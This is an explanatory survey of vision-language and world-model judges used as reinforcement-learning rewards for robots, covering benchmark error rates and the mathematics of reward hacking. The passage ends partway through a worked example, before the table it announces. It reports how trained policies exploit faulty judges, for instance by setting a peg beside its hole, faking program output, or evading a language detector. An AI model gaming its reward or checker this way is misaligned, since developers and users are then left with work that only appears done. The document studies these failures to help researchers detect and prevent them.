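# Vision-language and world-model feasibility judges as reinforcement-learning rewards: how their errors get exploited

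## What a feasibility judge is and how its verdict becomes a reward

A feasibility judge is a model that rates, from images, video or a predicted future, whether an action can achieve its goal in the physical world. Roboticists use judges to screen a robot's plans, to grade its attempts, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a method in which a control program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Using the judge's rating as the reward saves a lot of labor, because nobody has to watch every attempt or write a reward formula for each task. But the program learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly, which includes some failed attempts.

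In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot arm to insert a square part, a version of the peg-in-hole problem. Their judge is a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images or video with text and outputs text or scores. It receives a task description and pictures from several cameras showing the start, the goal, and the scene before and after each movement. From these it estimates how far the movement advanced the task. The training program turns the estimates into a running progress figure between 0 and 1 and rewards the arm for raising it, with a bonus of 1 when the figure reaches 0.95. The trained arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 7 for an arm trained only to imitate 50 human demonstrations. Across the study's eight real-world tasks, training took about 150 attempts on average, or roughly an hour on the robot.

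During training, the part counted as inserted based on the 0.95 threshold rather than a depth gauge, and insertion is hard to see. In the simulated task in *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning* (2026), the camera's view of the surfaces in contact is badly blocked, and an attempt succeeds only if at least 5.25 cm of the 10.5 cm peg is in the hole. A judge has to infer that depth from pictures, while a simulator can report it exactly.

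### Plausible, feasible, successful

An action's plausibility, feasibility and success are easy to confuse. An action is plausible if it sounds like a sensible way to reach the goal. It is feasible if this robot can use it to reach the goal in this scene. It is successful if the robot tried it and reached the goal.

A language model asked about a spilled drink may recommend a vacuum cleaner, which does not help if the robot cannot use one or the kitchen has none (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, 2022). Plausible actions can also be infeasible for less obvious reasons. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that a sensible spot to put an object down may be outside the arm's reach. According to *CWM* (2026), most of the action lists that an agent must choose from in text-based simulated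 worlds are long and full of options that make linguistic sense but are physically wrong.

A feasible action can still fail. A peg that fits its hole can slip in the gripper on the way down, and *TacZero* (2026), a study of peg insertion, counts such a trial as a failure. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper misalignment of just 1 mm that makes the whole attempt fail.

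NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025) tests the three properties separately. Its tests cover predicting the next plausible action toward a goal, judging whether a specific action is possible, and judging whether the task in a video is complete. The separation matters for checking a judge as well as for building one, because feasibility is harder to verify than success. A sensor or a careful observer can confirm that a task succeeded, but checking whether an action is feasible takes an attempt, and one failed attempt does not prove that the action was impossible. This is probably one reason researchers have tested retrospective verdicts (judgments of success or progress from a recording of the attempt) far more often than prospective verdicts, which a judge gives before the robot acts.

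### SayCan and the first success detectors

SayCan, the kitchen robot system that Ahn and colleagues built in 2022, scored each skill in a fixed repertoire for plausibility and feasibility, then multiplied the two scores. One such skill was "pick up the sponge". For plausibility, a language model estimated the probability that the skill's description was a useful next step for the user's instruction. For feasibility, a separate value function, which the team trained by reinforcement learning, estimated the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state. The system ran the skill with the highest product, added it to the plan, and scored all the skills again. Multiplying the scores assumes that a skill makes no progress if it fails.

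SayCan planned better with its feasibility term, the value function. Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters accepted 84% of the full system's plans, compared with 67% when it used the language score alone. On the 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, acceptance fell from 64% to 18% without the value function. The robot carried out 74% of all the instructions using the full system. The value function gave prospective verdicts, which the system used only to choose among skills it already had.

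A year later, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) studied retrospective judging in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. They treated success detection as a yes-or-no question about a short video clip, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?", and fine-tuned the VLM Flamingo on clips that people had labeled. On gear insertion filmed from the familiar camera, it reached 94% to 96% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, where 50% is chance). Du and colleagues wrote that researchers would need to look more closely at reward hacking and the effect of false positives (failed or infeasible attempts that the judge scores as successes) before using such a detector as a reward.

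### Three forms of judge

The simplest form to describe is a VLM queried before the action. It takes the current image, the instruction and a proposed action, and returns a yes or no, a probability, or a ranking of several proposals. The affordance questions in *Cosmos-Reason1* have this form. *CWM* uses a similar, text-only judge to prune impossible options before planning starts.

In training, the judge is more commonly a VLM that receives the recording. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge a task description and the video of a whole attempt, and the judge returns a grade from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the final state shows no change relevant to the goal, a 4 that the robot missed a single minor requirement, and a 5 that it met every requirement. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes other judges,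 which take a single image, a clip, or a pair of states to compare, and return an absolute score, a change in progress, or a ranking. A single image is quick to score, but two scenes that look alike can mean different things depending on what came before. Comparing neighboring moments captures small changes, but the errors add up when a program chains many comparisons. The survey also distinguishes detecting success, usually a binary decision about the end state, from estimating progress, which requires placing the present moment within a longer task.

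A judge can also contain a world model, a model that predicts what a camera will see next, given past observations and, in robotics, the actions taken. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write it as a probability distribution over future states given the present state, a sequence of actions and an instruction. The judge's input is then the present scene and a candidate action, and its output is a score for the predicted future. Sudhakar and colleagues built a system of this kind:

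1. The robot's control program samples several candidate action sequences and keeps a varied subset.
2. A video model predicts the scene that each one would lead to.
3. A fine-tuned VLM compares the predicted scenes two at a time and votes for the one that shows more progress.
4. The robot executes the candidate with the most votes, and the cycle starts again.

The average success rate on real-world tasks rose by 11% without any change to the control program. *PhysReflect-VLA* (2026) does something similar without producing pictures. It predicts the next state in a compact abstract form, reconstructs the action from that prediction, and ranks candidates by how consistent the two are. Such verdicts are made before the robot acts, and either the predicted future or its rating can be wrong. Hou and colleagues also describe a shift from using world models to rank candidates to using them as learned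 simulators in which a robot trains on imagined attempts.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It chooses the actions, and one complete attempt by the policy is called a rollout. When a judge supplies the reward, training repeats four steps.

1. Rollout: the policy attempts the task, on a real robot or in simulation, while cameras record.
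2. Score: the judge receives the instruction and the recording and returns a number.
3. Advantage: the training program subtracts what the policy could expect to earn in that situation. The remainder, the advantage, is positive for a better-than-usual attempt.
4. Update: the program adjusts the policy so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

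Two algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates advantages using a second network that predicts future reward, and it clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second network and instead compares each rollout's reward with the average for a group of rollouts on the same task. Many set-ups add a KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from moving away from its starting behavior.

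The judge passes only a score to the policy, so the update treats a failed attempt that scores well exactly as it would treat a success.

How the program converts the verdict into a reward also matters, especially when the judge reports progress at every step. If the policy is rewarded for each rise in progress, it can collect a high total by reaching a fairly advanced state and staying there. This happens because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, which makes the total reward equal, up to constants, to a discounted sum of the progress figures along the way. Tan and colleagues instead set the reward to γ times the new progress figure minus the old one. Over a long attempt, these rewards cancel down to a constant that depends only on the starting state, so the completion bonus determines the best policy. When they removed this correction,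 average success on three real-world tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3% because the robot settled into states that were nearly good enough. The correction protects the goal that the bonus defines, but in their system the judge also awards the bonus.

### Proxy reward and true outcome

The judge's score is a proxy reward, while the true outcome is what happened, measured independently of the judge. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots against frozen VLM judges, one of which scores eight frames of each rollout. They read the true outcome from the simulator's internal state, which the judges never receive. For example, the middle drawer counts as open if it has moved at least 54 mm, whatever the judge's score. On real hardware, a person can determine the true outcome. In *TacZero*, the VLM that steers the robot also reports when it has finished, but the experimenter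 decides success by inspection, without relying on that report.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through behavior that does not achieve the intended task. Peg insertion is a clear example, although the reward here came from a hand-written formula instead of a judge. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) first rewarded a simulated robot for shrinking the straight-line distance between points on the peg and their target positions in the hole. When the policy could not get the peg into a tight hole, it set the peg down beside the hole at nearly the right height, which reduced the vertical error and raised the reward. In a test on a hexagonal hole without force sensing, the final success rate was 0 with this reward and 70.8% with a redesigned one that rewarded depth in proportion to sideways alignment.

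An engineer can find the fault in such a formula by reading it, but a VLM's faults lie in millions or billions of learned weights and appear only when a recording triggers them. Tan and colleagues expect exploration to take a policy into situations that the judge's training data did not cover, where the judge may return spuriously high scores.

An imperfect proxy can still train a useful policy. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm with the same reinforcement learning method using rewards from a person and from two VLM judges, and tested each resulting policy over 20 trials. The starting policy opened a drawer 10% of the time. Training raised that to 90% with the human reward, 80% with the team's own judge, and 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. On moving a toy monkey onto a towel, success rose from 5% to 75%, 50% and 10% with the same three rewards. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic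 Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that success on four real-world tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. All of these judges gave retrospective verdicts.

A judge's errors matter much more when a policy can exploit them often. SayCan and the system of Sudhakar and colleagues use the judge's verdicts to choose among candidates without changing the process that generates them, so the judge faces little selection pressure. In *CriticHack*, by contrast, each main training run consists of 40 iterations of 126 rollouts, or 5,040 scored attempts, and every iteration changes the policy that produces the next batch.

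Suppose the judge mistakenly gives a high score to one failed attempt in a hundred. A planner that scores five bad candidates before acting has about a 5% chance of encountering such an error. A training batch of 126 failed attempts has about a 72% chance of containing at least one, and the update then makes that kind of attempt more common in the next batch.

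## Where vision-language judges misread physical outcomes

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLM judges on 2,197 recorded robot attempts, and even the best judge was wrong about a quarter of the time. The recordings show ordinary robot operation, staged mistakes and edited demonstrations, so the judges make these errors even before any policy has trained against them.

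### Object motion and physical contact

Every FailBench verdict is a yes-or-no answer given after the attempt. Navasardyan and colleagues drew the attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two in simulation. Most earlier benchmarks came from a single collection effort, and their makers often created the failures, for instance by altering a successful demonstration. A judge can do well on such a test by recognizing traces of the alteration. Three quarters of FailBench's failures happened on their own, as when a peg stopped just short of insertion.

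The table gives balanced accuracy (0.50 is chance) for seven of the judges. The mean covers the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures.

| Judge | Type | Mean | Staged mistakes (RoboFAC) | Bin picking (PhAIL) | Assembly (REASSEMBLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | General-purpose | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
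| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | General-purpose | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward 8B | Reward model | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM 1.0 | Trained for robot work | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the visual evidence needed to judge the outcome, and less to the robot or the type of task. Judges score close to perfect when they can tell the outcome from which object moved, but little better than chance when it depends on contact, such as whether the gripper closed around a part or beside it. The hardest real-world set was the assembly recordings, which show a robot arm fitting and removing parts on a standard task board. The 13 judges averaged 0.52 on this set and none exceeded 0.60, even though each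 clip included two outside views and one from the robot's wrist.

The scores are better supported than the explanation for them. The team inspected a small share of the errors by hand, without a fixed protocol, and did not label the attempts by the kind of evidence needed to judge them. The sources also differ in other ways. People made RoboFAC's mistakes on purpose, which may make them easier to spot, and the assembly clips involve small parts and knowledge of a particular board. The 0.60 ceiling is approximate because it is based on only 124 assembly clips. Gemma 4 scored 0.61 in a later run, and hiding the irrelevant part of the picture raised that to 0.65. Contact is still a plausible cause of the errors, because the area that shows whether a peg is fully in its hole covers a few dozen pixels in a shot of the whole workspace.

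The hand inspection also showed that the judges usually caught wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. This may hold only for the stronger judges. On a set where half of the failures involve the wrong object and the other half a wrong placement or state, Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.79, but GPT-4o only 0.57.

FailBench may also be easier than the recordings a judge would score during training. For three of its sources, it excludes attempts with an intermediate grade, such as "suboptimal" or "partial progress", because their labels were ambiguous. A policy that is slowly learning a task is likely to produce many such attempts.

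### Which way the errors lean

Balanced accuracy gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, even though in training a false positive rewards a failure and a false negative leaves a success unrewarded.

One FailBench source consists of 30 scripted household episodes, all failures, so every episode a judge passes is a false positive. Gemini 3 Flash labeled 12 as failures in the main comparison and 17 in a later run. GPT-4o labeled 16 as failures, and Gemma 4 labeled 22 and then 19. The set is small and the counts vary between runs, but each of these judges passed at least a quarter of the failed attempts.

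Gemma 4's written reasoning suggests how these misjudgments happen. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the model often identifies the doubtful detail and then scores a success anyway. After a failed attempt to stack objects, its reasoning ends, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another episode, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl stays empty in every later frame, yet the model's final check reports the apple inside it. In a third, grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera angle but are still on the table in the other two views, and the model answered "success". The team concludes that the model assumes success unless it finds proof of failure. They based this conclusion on an informal reading of one model's reasoning, and they assume but have not shown that the other judges behave the same way.

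Gemma 4 wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones, an average of 1,868 characters compared with 1,464. Hard cases probably cause both longer reasoning and more errors, so the difference does not show that reasoning makes the verdicts worse. It does make it unlikely that the model errs because it reasons too briefly about difficult recordings.

Some judges instead err heavily toward calling attempts failures. On the balanced RoboFAC set, the specialist detector RoboFAC-7B labeled all 30 failures correctly but also called 28 of the 30 successes failures. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in their test were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well. Such a judge rarely rewards a failed attempt, but a policy could learn very little from it.

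The judges' mistakes overlap only partly. On average, two judges were both wrong on 28% of the attempts that at least one of them got wrong. Even so, a majority vote of the three strongest judges scored only slightly higher than the best one alone in that comparison, 0.78 against 0.76, and it scored only 0.55 on assembly.

Graded verdicts have similar problems. Lee and colleagues gave 22 VLMs the task descriptions and videos of 2,831 robot episodes, asked for the 1-to-5 grade described earlier, and measured the average distance from the correct grade. Their own RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, 0.67, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.69 and GPT-5 with 0.81. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came 11th with 0.91, despite its robotics training. GPT-5.2 came sixth, behind the older and smaller GPT-5 mini, so the ranking does not simply follow general ability. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because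 the team used it to generate and check many of the labels, and the human annotators saw its explanations when they verified the labels.

A judge's average error can also hide large differences between robots and tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.40 on one set of picking and stacking tasks, but 1.49 on a set in which the robot shifts and turns objects without grasping them. RoboReward 8B's error ranged from 0.10 on a pick-and-place set to 1.39 on two-armed towel handling. These figures don't show whether a judge grades too high or too low, since grading every attempt one point too high gives the same error as grading every attempt one point too low.

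Lee and colleagues also show that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 graded some videos too high and others too low. In one video, the gripper misses a drawer's handle and the drawer stays closed, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, it reported fingers closing around the handle and the box moving with the arm. In a second video, the robot opens the drawer, but the model gave it a 2. Its description stopped before the pull, with the gripper apparently ready to grasp. A third video ends with a toy monkey hanging above a towel, but the model described a completed placement and gave it a 5. In all three cases, the model described the objects and setting well but got the decisive event wrong. The team suggests that it fills gaps in the visual evidence with what usually happens in such a task.

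### The same video under a different instruction

A judge can also score the same robot behavior differently when the instruction is reworded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, paired 2,390 real-robot recordings with 21,673 verified paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases swap words, others rearrange the sentence, and others switch between describing the action and describing the goal. Although the meaning stayed the same, a paraphrase alone could change the progress score substantially, and sometimes it changed the verdict from failure to success.

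Jeung and colleagues found this instability in both proprietary and open models, and it grew as the wording moved further from the original. Using larger models or explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Dedicated reward models, trained on recordings with progress labels, were much more stable. However, a judge can be stable without being accurate, for example by answering "failure" to everything.

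*GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark built on six simple grid worlds, reports that harmless changes to the order of the evidence or the way the scene is drawn also alter VLM judges' verdicts. It suggests that these judges may not reliably track how each action changes the state of the world. That would be a serious flaw in judging robots too, although grid worlds lack the contact and occlusion of a real workspace.

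These results all concern retrospective judging. A policy cannot reword its own instruction, so it cannot flip the judge's verdict this way. But many training runs use one fixed sentence per task, and if the judge is lenient under that wording, every rollout is affected. Testing the judge on several paraphrases before training would reveal this.

### Verdicts before the action

The clearest evidence on verdicts given before a robot acts concerns reach. Reach depends on the robot's dimensions and joint limits, and a picture of the scene may show neither.

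*PhysVLM* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested models with questions such as whether an object was within a robot's reach. The test has 1,000 questions about four simulated arms and 300 about two real ones. GPT-4o scored 57.0 overall, Claude 3.5 scored 56.4 and GPT-4o mini scored 52.8. A language model gave each answer 5 points if it was right and 1 if it was wrong, and the team converted the average to a percentage. If that percentage is a share of the five available points, a score of 57 means about 46% of the answers were right.

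The team then supplied the missing information as a visual map. For each arm, they sampled joint angles that the hardware allows, calculated the gripper's position for each sample, and stored the positions as a grid. A depth camera locates the visible points in the scene, and the map grays out those outside the grid. With this map, GPT-4o's overall score rose to 61.3. The gain was larger on the real arms, where the score rose from 56.7 to 66.6 on one and from 61.5 to 68.1 on the other.

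Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model, PhysVLM-3B, to use the map. It scored 71.0 overall, but only 64.1 and 63.0 on the two real arms, which were new to it. GPT-4o with the map did better on both. Without the map, PhysVLM-3B's performance dropped to roughly the level of the general-purpose models, so most of the benefit came from telling the model about the arm. The map checks only whether the gripper can reach a position, so an object behind an obstacle could still count as reachable.

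The models' plans for a real robot also failed more often when some objects were out of reach. GPT-4o's plans succeeded 75.9% of the time when every object was in range, but only 35.8% when the robot had to move closer to some objects first. PhysVLM-3B's success rate fell from 69.2% to 48.4%. A planner can therefore seem competent if it is tested only on scenes where every action is feasible. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

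*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a broader idea of feasibility. Its benchmark, Causal-Plan-Bench, has 1,200 questions, mostly about first-person videos of everyday and factory work. Of these, 300 are about executability, the conditions that make an action physically possible. Some cover spatial conditions, such as having enough room, and others cover an object's properties, such as whether someone can grasp or open it. The rest are about why the action in the clip was possible at that moment. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing would get about 25% right.

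GPT-6 Astra answered 46.3% of the executability questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 39.7%. The team deliberately made the questions hard by selecting the most challenging scenarios and writing misleading alternatives. On the benchmark's overall scale, human experts scored 87.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 43.0.

Lu and colleagues repeated the test without any visual information to check whether models could answer from language alone. GPT-5.6 Sol then got 24.3% of the executability questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.3%, which is no better than guessing. The models therefore use the video and can't identify the right answers just from how plausible the wording sounds. But the video improved their accuracy by only 15 to 17 percentage points.

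Causal-Plan-Bench still tests feasibility judges only indirectly, because the action in each clip takes place. The model explains why the action was possible and never has to reject an impossible one. A judge that explains preconditions poorly will probably also fail to notice when they are missing, but the benchmark does not measure how often a judge would approve an infeasible action. FailBench has a few examples of that error, though its verdicts come after the attempt. Gemma 4 judged attempts successful even though a bowl sat upside down throughout the recording or a knife lay across the opening. It apparently checked that the robot made the right motion but not whether the scene allowed the goal.

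### What embodied training improves

Embodied training, which means training a model on data about robots or physical interaction, helps most clearly on material that resembles the training data. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B on 45,000 scored episodes and reduced its grading error on their benchmark from 0.89 to 0.67. Lu and colleagues trained the same base model on a million examples of causal reasoning, which raised its executability score from 38.7% to 48.0%. That is better than GPT-6 Astra by the equivalent of five questions out of 300. Some of the improvement carried over to three outside benchmarks, where their model gained 3.5 to 4.9 points.

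Judging success on unfamiliar recordings is different. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialist judges with the general-purpose models from which their developers had started, using the same prompts and settings. Every specialist had a lower mean score than its base model:

| Specialist | Specialist's score | Base model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
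| ViFailback 8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC 7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense 3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Guardian nearly tied with its base model on FailBench because FailBench includes two sets from Guardian's own benchmark. Without those sets, Guardian scored 0.596 and its base model scored 0.639.

RoboReward 8B thus looks better than its base model in one study and worse in the other, probably partly because it does better on familiar data. It tied with the base model at 0.71 on the FailBench clips from its own benchmark, and was one point ahead on another source that had contributed to its training data. It fell far behind on other sources, scoring 0.48 against 0.67 on one of the simulated sets. FailBench also uses yes-or-no answers and leaves out near-complete attempts, while the original benchmark gives partial credit for a grade that is close. Anyone choosing a judge for a new robot should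 therefore test it on recordings from that robot, whatever its published score.

Broader embodied training does not solve this problem either. *Bridging VLMs and Embodied Intelligence with Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20.3% improvement over its base model after training that rewarded six abilities, including evaluating task success. This figure is an overall one, so it does not show how much the model improved at judging success. In FailBench, the two models that had embodied training without a focus on detecting failures scored 0.61 and 0.54, and both were at chance on assembly.

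The retrospective tests also omit the newest models. FailBench's best judge dates from 2025, as does GPT-5.2, one of the latest models in the ranking by Lee and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by almost seven points on executability, so newer models may well judge recordings better too. But they may still make basic perception errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses in the models it examined on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The questions range from reading text to tracking objects, but they do not directly test how well models judge robots.

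### Errors a policy could produce

A judge's error is most dangerous in training if the policy's actions can cause it. The policy controls the robot's movements, and through them what the cameras see, but not the wording of the instruction or the order in which the judge receives the frames. The last column below applies this distinction, with "deliberately" meaning that rewards could steer the policy toward the error. These entries are inferences, because the benchmarks measured the judges' errors without training a policy to produce them.

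| Type of error | Evidence | Verdict | Could a policy produce it deliberately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing contact counts as contact | No judge above 0.60 on assembly (Navasardyan and colleagues) | Retrospective | Yes, by stopping just short of insertion or closing the gripper beside the part |
| An ambiguous view counts as success | Toy held above a towel graded 5 out of 5 (Lee and colleagues) | Retrospective | Yes, by moving objects to where they look right on camera |
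| The judge reports an event that did not happen | Closed drawer graded 5 out of 5 (Lee and colleagues) | Retrospective | Yes, if a particular movement triggers the error repeatedly |
| The wrong object counts as the right one | GPT-4o at 0.57 on a set where half of the failures are of this type (Navasardyan and colleagues) | Retrospective | Yes, by handling whichever object is easier |
| A success counts as a failure | Open drawer graded 2 out of 5 (Lee and colleagues) | Retrospective | Yes, but the low reward steers the policy away from it |
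| The verdict changes with the wording | Paraphrases turn failures into successes (Jeung and colleagues) | Retrospective | No, but a lenient wording can inflate the rewards for a whole task |
| The verdict changes with the order of the evidence | Unstable verdicts in grid worlds (*GridWM-Judge*) | Retrospective | No |
| An unreachable object counts as reachable | GPT-4o at 57.0 without a reach map (Zhou and colleagues) | Prospective | Yes, if the policy proposes the actions that the judge rates |
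| The judge overlooks a missing precondition | GPT-6 Astra at 46.3% on executability (Lu and colleagues) | Prospective, indirect evidence | Yes, if the policy proposes the actions that the judge rates |

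## How training turns a judge's errors into behavior

Random mistakes by a judge mostly slow training, but mistakes that a policy triggers through its own behavior can change what it learns, even if they are rare at the start. The mathematics is the same for prospective and retrospective verdicts because it depends only on which scores go with which behavior. The supporting experiments mostly come from outside robotics. They concern language models whose answers a program checked afterward, so they are evidence about retrospective verdicts.

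### When errors are harmless

Take a judge that answers yes or no, with a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of successes that it passes, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of failures that it passes. Suppose that both rates depend on nothing except the true outcome. A policy that succeeds with probability s then earns an average reward of

TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × s

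The first term is the same for every policy. As long as TPR is larger than FPR, the second term rises with s, so the policy with the highest success rate also earns the highest reward. The judge's errors only shrink the difference in reward between a good policy and a bad one, by a factor of TPR − FPR. Statisticians call this factor Youden's index, or J, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The best mean score on FailBench, 0.77, therefore corresponds to a J of 0.54, and the best score on its assembly recordings, 0.60, to a J of 0.20.

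Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this on a language model that writes Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests and then flipped verdicts at random, at set rates. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training. After training, it solved 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% with J at 0.7, 13.4% with J at 0, and 0.16% with J at −0.1. The type of error also mattered a little. With J at 0.3, the model solved 16.0% if all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% if they were all false positives.

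Their analysis predicts that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same result as training with a perfect judge, only more slowly. The runs were too short to confirm this, and the prediction does not hold under a KL penalty. If the reward is multiplied by J while the penalty stays the same, the penalty becomes 1/J times as strong relative to the reward. At a J of 0.20, it is five times as strong, so the policy settles closer to where it started.

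Other experiments also show limits to the harmless case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes work by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. In El Mansouri's experiments, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that drop may come from the training set-up, which left out the usual clipping of updates.

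### Errors that the policy can trigger

When a model judges a robot's task, its errors usually depend on more than the true outcome. The robot's policy can trigger some of these errors, for instance by holding a toy above a towel instead of putting it down.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors by deliberately adding them to a perfect checker. They trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models answered about 20% correctly before training and about 90% after training with the unaltered checker.

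One planted fault made the checker accept any wrong answer close enough to the right one. Within about 50 training steps, nearly every wrong answer passed. The training method compares each rollout with its group, so once almost all rollouts earned the same reward, there was little to learn from. Accuracy stopped rising well below the normal result. A judge that accepts a peg stopped just short of full insertion has much the same fault.

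Egashira and colleagues then cut the accepted range in half, so that the checker passed near misses on only one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer errors at the start of training, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo3-7B. The models probably learned from the one-sided range to aim too high or too low. A judge's error rate on the starting policy is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors will harm the trained model.

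Another fault made the checker pass every answer that contained a particular word. Final accuracy was 85.6% with the unaltered checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can open with "Certainly" and still solve the problem correctly, but to use "python", the models learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output.

Across many trigger phrases, the result depended largely on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were more or less accurate than average. Among phrases associated with wrong answers, common ones caused a collapse, while rare ones tended to die out because correct answers earned rewards more reliably at first. Gupta and Joshi add that the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

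Systematic false negatives did less harm, because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen3 switched to Chinese. OLMo3 kept writing in English but added repeated words that confused the language detector. Both models still learned the task, but late.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their survey that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. However, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The case for applying the conclusion to robots rests more on the mathematical argument than on these studies.

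### How reward changes the frequency of each behavior

Training with a KL penalty has a best possible policy that one can write down exactly. Call the starting policy π₀, the trained policy π, and the judge's score for a rollout r. Training tries to maximize

average r under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard objective for training language models on human feedback. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained policy's rollouts. It is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence, so 1/β measures how strongly training pushes toward high scores.

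To find the best policy, define a new distribution over rollouts:

π\* = π₀ × exp(r/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the best policy is π\*. Under π\*, each rollout's new frequency is proportional to its old frequency times exp(r/β).

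Under the formula, a score difference of 0.1 between two rollouts changes their relative frequency by a factor of 1.2 when 1/β is 2 and 7.4 when 1/β is 20, regardless of the true outcomes.

The formula also roughly describes training without an explicit penalty. Rad and colleagues show that an idealized small update multiplies each behavior's frequency by exp(step size × advantage). These factors multiply over many updates, so longer training acts like a larger 1/β.

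Under weak optimization, when 1/β is small, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. The frequency of any type of outcome then changes by a factor of about

1 + (average score of that outcome − average score of all rollouts) / β

Training makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the overall average, and less common if it is below. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison to explain why training on human preferences can make language models more inclined to flatter. Luo and colleagues apply this comparison to robots.

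An outcome's score should be compared with the average score of the rollouts it can replace, which is usually all of them. But suppose a robot nearly always picks up one of two cubes, and training mainly changes which one. Picking up the wrong cube then replaces picking up the right one, so it becomes more common only if it scores higher.

### A worked example

Suppose a starting policy succeeds in 20% of its rollouts, handles the wrong object in 15%, and fails in some other way in 65%. The judge scores every success 0.65, every wrong-object failure 0.60, and every other failure 0.20. It ranks the outcomes sensibly, with successes at the top.

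The average score is 0.35, and both successes and wrong-object failures score above it. At 1/β = 2, multiplying each share by exp(2r) and rescaling gives about 33% successes, 23% wrong-object failures and 44% other failures. Training has made the policy succeed more often, but also handle the wrong object more often. Both shares grow because the other failures score low and become less common.

In a second version of the example, half of the wrong-object failures score 0.90 and the other half 0.30, perhaps because one camera view hides the mistake. Their average is still 0.60. The table shows what happens to both versions as the optimization gets stronger. Other failures make up the rest.

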